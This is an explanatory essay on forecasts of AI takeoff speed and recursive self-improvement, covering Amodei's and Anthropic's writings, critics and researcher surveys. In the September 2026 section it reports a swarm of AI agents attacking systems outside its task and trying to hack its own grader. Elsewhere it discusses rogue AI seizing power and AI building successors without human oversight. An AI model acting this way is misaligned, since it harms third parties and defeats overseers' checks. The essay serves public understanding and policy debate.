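Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how the world might change in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right. He prefers this term to AGI and uses it for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

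He rejects two predictions about what such a country would do. One is that intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. The other is that it would add very little, because data and social habits already hold progress back. To find the answer in between, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it runs out of planes. Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much a task would gain from more intelligence if everything else stayed the same.

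He lists five things that could limit those returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Small errors grow so quickly in a chaotic system that even a huge computer can predict only slightly further ahead than a modest one.
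- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and old habits slow down technologies that already work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation uses some energy.

Suppose that developing a drug takes nine years of work that smarter researchers could speed up and one year of waiting for experiments. Researchers who think ten times as fast would finish in 1.9 years instead of ten. Making them ten times faster again would save only about ten more months, and any speedups beyond that could save only about one more month in total.

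Amodei doesn't think these limits are all permanent. For example, an AI might develop cell models that replace slow animal experiments, or help redesign clinical trials. He expects AI to run into many obstacles at first and then gradually find ways around them.

Amodei's main forecast is that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He bases it on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Small groups of researchers make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. This suggests to him that talent is scarcer than laboratory time, and that with many more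 good researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average rate is the same for 1,000 years in ten as for 100 in one, but some delays occur only once. If a new laboratory and its first experiments take two years, little can come out in the first year, however many geniuses are available. Afterwards, thousands of projects can run at the same time.

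Amodei's main forecast works out at about ten years of technological progress per calendar year, the measure Cotra uses. This is very fast by any historical standard, but far slower than the centuries of progress within months that her fast takeoff camp expects.

### When does his clock start?

Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, so they are not an estimate of how long takeoff will last. AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields is already close to superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. On that definition, takeoff would be nearly over before the five to ten years began.

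Amodei's powerful AI might even meet the much higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*, which requires beating tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. In that time, 50,000 experts would do 500,000 person-years of work. A million geniuses thinking ten times as fast as people would do ten million person-years of work a year, matching the experts' total in under three weeks. This comparison is generous to the AI, because research doesn't divide up perfectly and the geniuses would have to wait for experiments, but it shows how far beyond human level his starting point is.

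So the essay contains no forecast of takeoff speed in Bostrom's sense. Amodei rejects the idea that AI would transform the world instantly, but he could still believe that AI would go from human level to powerful AI in a month.

Amodei comes closest to discussing a hard takeoff in a footnote, which says that AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be "smaller than you might imagine". He means the effect on science outside AI, and he expects AI itself to "continue to get smarter quickly". One objection is that the essay still describes a million AIs slightly cleverer than the best people, when several years of fast improvement should produce something radically cleverer. The footnote is only a partial answer, because a much smarter AI might also be much better at getting around the five limits.

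Another reason to be careful about using the essay as an argument against a hard takeoff is that the limits on Amodei's list that come from people apply only if the AI respects them. He acknowledges this, writing that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one, the discussion returns to risk. A rogue AI would not wait for regulators to approve its experiments, so the slow adoption of new medicines is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could seize power.

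### "This loop has already started"

Amodei wrote about the dangers of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He used the same definition of powerful AI and thought there was a decent chance of it within one or two years. In support, he wrote that AI had improved smoothly for a decade while the public alternated between declaring that progress had stalled and announcing a breakthrough.

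He added that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on its successors. "This loop has already started," he wrote, and he expected it to accelerate rapidly. He thought it might be "only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next without human help.

Amodei describes AI progress as a smooth curve that gets steeper, which is much closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's. Some of the essay sounds like a description of a hard takeoff because it includes a thought experiment in which a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears somewhere in about 2027. The country can take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

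He also disagrees with Yudkowsky about the outcome. He doesn't think that training will inevitably make AI seek power, and calls that prediction a vague argument that people mistake for proof. He thinks AI training is unpredictable, so dangerous behaviour is a real possibility but not a certainty. A person could accept all of this and still expect a hard takeoff, because these views are about an AI's goals and not how quickly it would improve.

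By June, Amodei was more worried about the difference in speed between AI and politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise and slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

### Three futures from Anthropic

That same month Anthropic published its own account of self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote it, so it shows the company's thinking more than Amodei's. They reported how much Claude had accelerated work at Anthropic and described three possible futures.

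In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because current methods can't produce good research judgment or because chips and electricity run short. They considered this unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people still choose research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They thought the evidence pointed towards this future.

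In the third scenario, AI designs its own successors, and how fast it improves depends on computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods. This is the scenario that could become a hard takeoff. But Favaro and Clark added that full self-improvement would not immediately change how factories, markets or societies work. More intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election. Such bottlenecks would set the pace most people experience, "even if the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute".

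This is Amodei's 2024 argument applied to a faster AI. It is reassuring about the speed of economic change but much less so about control, because outsiders might still have little warning of what was happening in the lab.

Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to "have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026) described this in the Fortune article *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* as urging an industry-wide pause. That overstates it, because Anthropic was asking for the means to make a pause work, such as ways to check that nobody was secretly continuing, and had not called for one to begin.

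Others doubted the company's motives. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in the text "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". A company that is about to sell shares benefits when investors think its product is close to improving itself, but this benefit doesn't make the belief insincere or false.

### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

Amodei changed his mind most clearly about whether anyone could slow AI down. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He thought powerful AI was too easy to build, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped.

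Pressure for a slowdown grew over the summer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over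 the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Shlegeris made a similar case in his reply to MIRI.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

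He kept to that distinction in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He still thought, as he had in January, that nobody could stop AI, but he had since decided that companies and governments could slow it by a useful amount.

### The waiting period and the training delay

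The November essay outlines legislation, including a speed limit to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement. He means AI that builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously.

He suggests a waiting period to prevent it. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

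This would set a minimum for what Ord calls generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. The earlier example of ten doublings at r = 2, with the first taking six months, roughly illustrates the effect. Without a minimum, the last six doublings take about four and a half months in total. If no doubling could take less than 60 days, those six would take about a year, and all ten would take 27 months instead of 20. A 14-day minimum would affect only the last two doublings and add about nine days. The effect of real waiting periods would be less simple, because older models could continue doing research in the meantime.

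Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Axios reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

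The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
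| 60–90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |

Critics who say that Anthropic's measures delay things by only days are therefore right about the training delay but not about the waiting period. The training delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it. A waiting period applies to each new AI model, so its effects add up. Lifland thinks the model behind these estimates slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay, and says the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain.

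Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a long time. He was comparing it with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and a company that is two or three months ahead loses much of that lead by waiting six weeks. The AI Futures Project was asking how much later dangerous AI would arrive, and the same delay can give the world very little extra time.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei on a more basic point, which is how much time people need. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", while the AI Futures Project thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. No American company is that far ahead of China, so the group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement.

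### Does pacing imply belief in a hard takeoff?

A waiting period adds little delay if takeoff is slow. If each generation of AI took two years to build, waiting 60 days before using it for research would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%. The rule matters when generations would otherwise follow one another within weeks, so it makes sense only for someone who thinks very rapid self-improvement is a real possibility. They don't have to think it likely. A government that put the chance at 10% could reasonably adopt the same rule.

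The policy alone therefore shows that Amodei is unwilling to assume there won't be a hard takeoff. His reasons for it go further, because he wrote in September that self-improvement was already making AI advance drastically faster. In 2024 he had played down the effects of AI improving AI, but two years later he thought it could become too fast for people to understand and control their systems. His view did change, although the earlier remark was about science in general and the later one was about control of AI.

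Other parts of his plan fit badly with the classic picture of foom. Passing laws, placing evaluators inside companies and negotiating with China all take months or years, so they would help little if AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week. He also describes several companies that stay within a few months of each other, rather than one that leaves the rest of the world behind. A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if the last step to superintelligence were very fast.

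People have placed Amodei in very different camps. In 2024 he said that some called him a "doomer" because he talked so much about risk, and he rejected the label. Readers who see him as a gradualist can cite the five limits and his dismissal of an overnight singularity, while those who think he expects a hard takeoff can cite his 2026 remarks about the feedback loop.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, instead criticises Amodei's actions, saying that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. Amodei denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster" than others build unsafe AI. He hopes that good practices at a successful company will spread to its competitors. But he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Amodei's own words therefore give some support to Mowshowitz's description,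 though it concerns what Anthropic does and not how fast Amodei expects takeoff to be.

Amodei's writing is best described as predicting that AI will improve smoothly but very fast, and that the physical world will then change somewhat more slowly. He has not said how long he expects AI to take to get from human level to far beyond it.

### Hassabis on closing the loop

Hassabis used the term "hard takeoff" in a June 2025 interview with Steven Levy of Wired. He described a scenario in which AGI is extremely fast at programming its own successors, so that a slight lead could become an enormous one within days. He said it was unclear whether this would happen. He guessed that the shift would be more incremental, and that digital intelligence would need perhaps another decade or more to affect much of the real world.

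This is one of the clearest statements on the subject by the head of an AI laboratory, because he addresses both speed and locality and says which outcome he thinks is more likely. But it is only a guess, and the second half is about how quickly AI spreads through the economy rather than takeoff.

Hassabis seems to think "incremental" change can still be fast. That August he told The Guardian that the change could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, the change he describes would take about a decade.

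At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei discussed what would follow AGI. Amodei expected AI to take over most software engineering soon and so help to build its successors. Hassabis was less confident and said it remained to be seen whether AI could improve itself without people. He argued that AI can make quick progress in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but that checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment. He also thought AI still lacked the ability to come up with the right question or theory.

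Amodei's five limits mainly restrict what a very intelligent AI could do in the world, while Hassabis also questioned whether AI could become that intelligent by improving itself. He pointed out that hardware might slow this down. If he is right about research judgment, self-improvement may speed up research without becoming a runaway process. AI has become much better at mathematics and research since January, when he expressed these doubts, so he may be less doubtful now.

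Hassabis also said in Davos that a somewhat slower pace than he expected would be good for society. Like Altman's early remarks about slow takeoff, this is a preference and not a forecast.

### What his institute has published

In September 2026 Google DeepMind set up the DeepMind Institute to publish essays on the consequences of AGI. Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika signed its launch text, which the institute introduces with the words "As we near AGI". Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, summed up the company's message as "AGI is close", which is a claim about timelines rather than takeoff.

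The institute's most relevant essay, Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026), came out in November. It sets out the same four routes from AGI to superintelligence as the longer report he and his colleagues published earlier that year. It lists recursive self-improvement last, though that doesn't mean Genewein thinks it the least likely. On his account, AI could still reach superintelligence by another route if Hassabis's doubts are justified and AI never becomes able to improve itself without people.

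This doesn't clearly favour a gradual takeoff, because one of the other routes is a new technical paradigm, which could arrive suddenly.

A second essay is more relevant to locality. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be "highly social", like earlier transitions in the history of life. This is very different from Yudkowsky's early picture of one program rewriting itself. But there could still be a single winner, because one company could own the whole society of agents.

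Genewein and Bratton's group signed these essays themselves, so they show which ideas Hassabis's institute takes seriously and not what he personally expects.

The 2016 email to Musk that court documents attribute to Hassabis shows that he knew the argument for a hard takeoff, but he doesn't predict one in it. Based on his public statements, he can be called a gradualist about what follows AGI, if "gradual" can mean a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within about ten years.

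## Who rejects the view, and how many researchers hold it?

Hassabis doubts that self-improving AI will leave everyone behind within days, but he expects change on a historic scale. Many critics of the hard takeoff view hold a similar position. Others reject takeoff altogether, because they think AI's feedback on its own development will stay weak or that AI will spread no faster than earlier technologies. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research counts much more against those who deny any takeoff than against those who expect a gradual one.

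In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims. They are that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams is a sceptic, but he thinks the best objections only show that these things will happen more slowly or on a smaller scale.

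One of his reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare. That is a sensible starting point, but it has led good forecasters to badly underestimate AI. Williams mentions a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Even Christiano, who lost his bet on this, had said 8%. But these forecasts were about AI's capabilities, and someone can underestimate those and still be right about takeoff.

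### Critics who deny any takeoff

The AI researcher François Chollet made one of the best-known cases against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) still cites him as a critic. Chollet argued that intelligence works only in an environment that suits it. A scientist's brain depends on a human body, an upbringing among other people, and books, tools and methods that no individual could have produced. If most of a scientist's ability comes from the surrounding civilisation, a better brain alone won't achieve much.

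But AI already has much of this environment. It learns from what people have written, uses the same software as human programmers and can work with thousands of copies of itself. The rest of what it needs for AI research is mostly a data centre. Chollet's argument therefore applies more strongly to an AI that has to invent a battery than to one that has to improve a training method.

Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since each discovery helps researchers make others, yet it hasn't exploded. Scientists put in exponentially more effort and get roughly steady progress. But this pattern would appear whether or not an explosion was possible. Suppose research effort doubles every ten years. If a technology doubles in quality every five years, the returns parameter r is 2, and if it takes 20 years, r is 0.5. In both cases, progress is steady while effort grows exponentially.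 The cases differ only once the technology does its own research, when progress speeds up if r is 2 and slows down if r is 0.5. So we can't settle the matter from the history of science without using it to estimate r, and the estimates for AI are mostly above 1 but very uncertain.

Chollet doesn't deny that people can build AGI. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that is trying to do so.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the premises more systematically in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The argument for an explosion requires AI's ability to grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human level, and Thorstad found that its defenders had given little support for this. He gave reasons to expect the opposite: ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up everything else, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains,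 for example in chess ratings. The chess example is weak because, as Ord showed, the same progress looks exponential on another scale. But Thorstad was right that much of the older literature simply assumed this growth. Good, for example, gave no estimate of returns.

Economists have since replaced that assumption with an explicit condition. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Automating research can then offset diminishing returns because better technology spreads between fields and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects are strong enough. Stating the condition answers Thorstad's complaint that the growth premise was vague, but it doesn't show that the real economy meets the condition.

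In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the much slower process of getting organisations to change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

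The best reply is that AI companies are unusually fast adopters. A laboratory needs nobody's permission to use its own model for research, whereas a hospital may need years to approve a new system. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the economic effects of a takeoff without preventing one inside a laboratory. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at coding or research for internal use.

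Narayanan remains a sceptic. In November 2026, Williams listed him among the "responsible sceptics" who accept that AI is improving rapidly.

### Critics who expect a gradual takeoff

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he is much less worried about AI than they are. He has long argued that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He thinks human-level AI needs a different design that learns how the world behaves, and in late 2025 he announced he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build systems of this kind.

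Much of what LeCun said about reasoning and planning is now out of date. According to Chan and colleagues, AI could complete only research tasks that took seconds in 2023, and the best systems now complete some that take experts hours or days. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, since robots still struggle with many household tasks.

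A missing ingredient is a reason to expect a later takeoff, but not necessarily a gradual one. If language models became good enough at AI research to find the design LeCun wants, AI might improve very suddenly.

LeCun has separate reasons for expecting gradual progress, which Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reconstruct in *Why They Disagree* from his 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. LeCun expected developers to improve AI step by step and to find countermeasures as problems appeared. He also thought breakthroughs would spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead, which is close to what Hanson argued in 2008.

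So far, ideas have spread quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. But if progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. Rapid copying may therefore prevent a decisive lead now but not during an intelligence explosion.

Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They found that the two men agree about what AI can do now and both consider human extinction unacceptable. The men disagree mostly about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

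Another argument accepts that AI might become superintelligent quickly but denies that it could then change the world quickly. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who tests one idea at a time. With probability β the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction q of the ideas are productive, the chance of choosing a productive one is

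β + (1 − β)q

If one idea in a hundred is productive, an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 picks a productive one about 11% of the time, while a perfect judge always does. Perfect judgment therefore makes discovery about nine times faster, and the speedup could never exceed ten times, however rare good ideas were. Better judgment doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect judge needed 902 units of time to make every discovery in a physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital field where each test was 100 times faster.

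The tenfold limit comes from assuming that β is 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and a lower β would raise the limit. The model also lets intelligence affect only which idea a researcher tests, so a cleverer researcher can't design a faster or more informative experiment. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields, including AI research and breaking into computers, are a partial exception. His argument therefore applies more to how soon a superintelligence could invent new physical technology than to how soon one could exist.

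The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that the software loop can sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough, which shows how much such estimates depend on the model behind them.

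Naam also wrote in his late September 2026 essay that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam's reading of the trend is therefore out of date, but he could still be right about the loop, because a weak loop can double the pace of progress and then stop producing gains.

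### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is a sceptic who still gives an intelligence explosion a substantial chance. In November 2026 he discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that he had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. According to Patel, Erdil gives around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In the conversation, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

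Erdil doubts that AI could keep getting much more out of the same computers and roughly the same real-world data. To produce about ten years of progress in six months, the self-improvement loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that it would.

Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot after that, and he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away" as it does. In expecting this, he partly assumes the acceleration that Erdil disputes, since a shortage of data is one thing that could prevent it.

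The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is smaller than their reputations suggest. A 20% chance means odds of four to one against, so if Erdil starts there, evidence four times as likely to appear if an explosion was coming as if one wasn't would raise him to 50%. If he starts at 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. After METR's report, he and his colleagues said this would probably happen in 2027.

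Much of the disagreement is also about timelines. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His 10–20% covers only the years through 2029, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks a hard takeoff is after that. According to Patel, both men think the world needs a serious plan whichever of them is right.

### What researchers say in surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about this in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 549 people from four groups and counted 170 responses (31%), with anyone who belonged to two groups counted twice. The largest group, with 72 responses, was made up of participants in AGI conferences in Oxford, who were unusually committed to building AGI. Only 29 responses came from the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

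They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a much larger sample. It drew replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022, about 15% of those the organisers could reach. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran it, call it the largest survey of its kind. But each participant received only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, and about 300 people answered each. Two of the questions started from AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

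| Survey | What happens after the starting point | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all responses | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences | The same | 15% | 90% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | The same | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |
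| AI Impacts, 2023 | Technology improves dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |

AI Impacts' remaining question presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 people, 29% thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. It is accurate to report either that fewer than a third of researchers find the argument likely or that most give it at least a roughly even chance.

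The wording explains part of the difference between these results and the median of 10%. The argument is that AI "could" cause a speed-up, so a person can accept it without expecting one. It also allows five years instead of two and includes the reasoning, which may persuade people who hadn't thought about it.

Another problem is that AI Impacts counted AI as "vastly better" if it was vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate, AI would become 81 times cheaper in two years. Anyone who read the question literally and expected that trend to continue should have given a very high probability. The low median suggests that most respondents were thinking much more about ability than price.

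None of the questions is about a hard takeoff in the full sense, with a single project, no warning and a takeoff lasting days. A two-year takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, so the chance of a fast one must be lower. The median of 10% is a probability that respondents gave, not the share of researchers who hold the view. Müller and Bostrom's mean for two years was 19%, almost twice the median, so some respondents must have given much higher numbers than the rest.

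The surveys give better evidence that few researchers think human-level AI is impossible. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% of responses said AI would never have an even chance of doing most human jobs. They also report that at an earlier conference, held in 2006 to mark 50 years of AI, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The questions and groups were different, so these figures don't measure a change in opinion.

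Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, citing technical limits such as computing power. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw large obstacles.

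The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, so these numbers can't be applied to the whole field. They also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which needn't be fast enough to count as a hard takeoff.

Even professional forecasters can misdescribe their own survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In November 2025 the institute reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. But the survey had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that this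 scenario best matched reality. Someone certain that the share will be 23% may still think the scenario has almost no chance of being the best match. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

In a pilot study run with the same institute, METR (2025) asked how likely it was that AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI first matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This question is more precise because it fixes the starting point and the size of the speed-up, and it avoids loaded terms such as "explosion". But with only eight experts and ten superforecasters, the study was too small to show what the field believes.

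Opinion has probably shifted since these surveys. According to 董's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote in October 2026 that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe an intelligence explosion might happen soon.

### The September 2026 white paper

Hinton was writing about a white paper that he and 21 others had published on 28 September, Chan and colleagues' study of what would happen if AI automated AI research. Its other authors include Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

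News reports focused on the scenario in which a year of progress takes about five weeks. That scenario assumes complete automation, steady returns to research and no other bottleneck, and even then the build-up makes it much slower than a takeoff in days. The reports don't estimate how likely the scenario is.

They do think automation could come soon. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once automation was complete, even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

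They also discuss five obstacles and are frank about how little evidence there is on some of them.

| Obstacle | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | Probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but the data are limited |
| Computing power for experiments | Mixed evidence |
| Shortage of data | Depends on the field, and may be worse in biology than in AI research |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | Needn't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, but nobody knows which tasks will remain |
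| Slow steps such as training runs | No direct evidence |

They conclude that automation hadn't yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching the threshold.

Axios made the authors' claim sound more definite than it was. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote that, according to the authors, AI that can automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, whereas they had said it could. Olson adds later that they consider one far from certain.

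The paper supports parts of the hard takeoff view. Chan and colleagues warn that an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and they want governments to consider a speed limit on AI progress and ways to shut down dangerous experiments. But they also describe milder outcomes, in which AI becomes superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it does in everything else, giving society more time. Physical experiments and supply chains might also slow the resulting technology, and rivals might catch up. The paper shows only that all 22 authors were willing to say that an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one.

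### The charge that it is marketing

Critics often say that the heads of AI laboratories talk up takeoff to attract money or gain influence, and they do have a motive to do so. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations, and other interviewees thought this encouraged companies to exaggerate. Talking up takeoff may also give company leaders more say over regulation, and expensive rules can hurt small competitors more than large ones.

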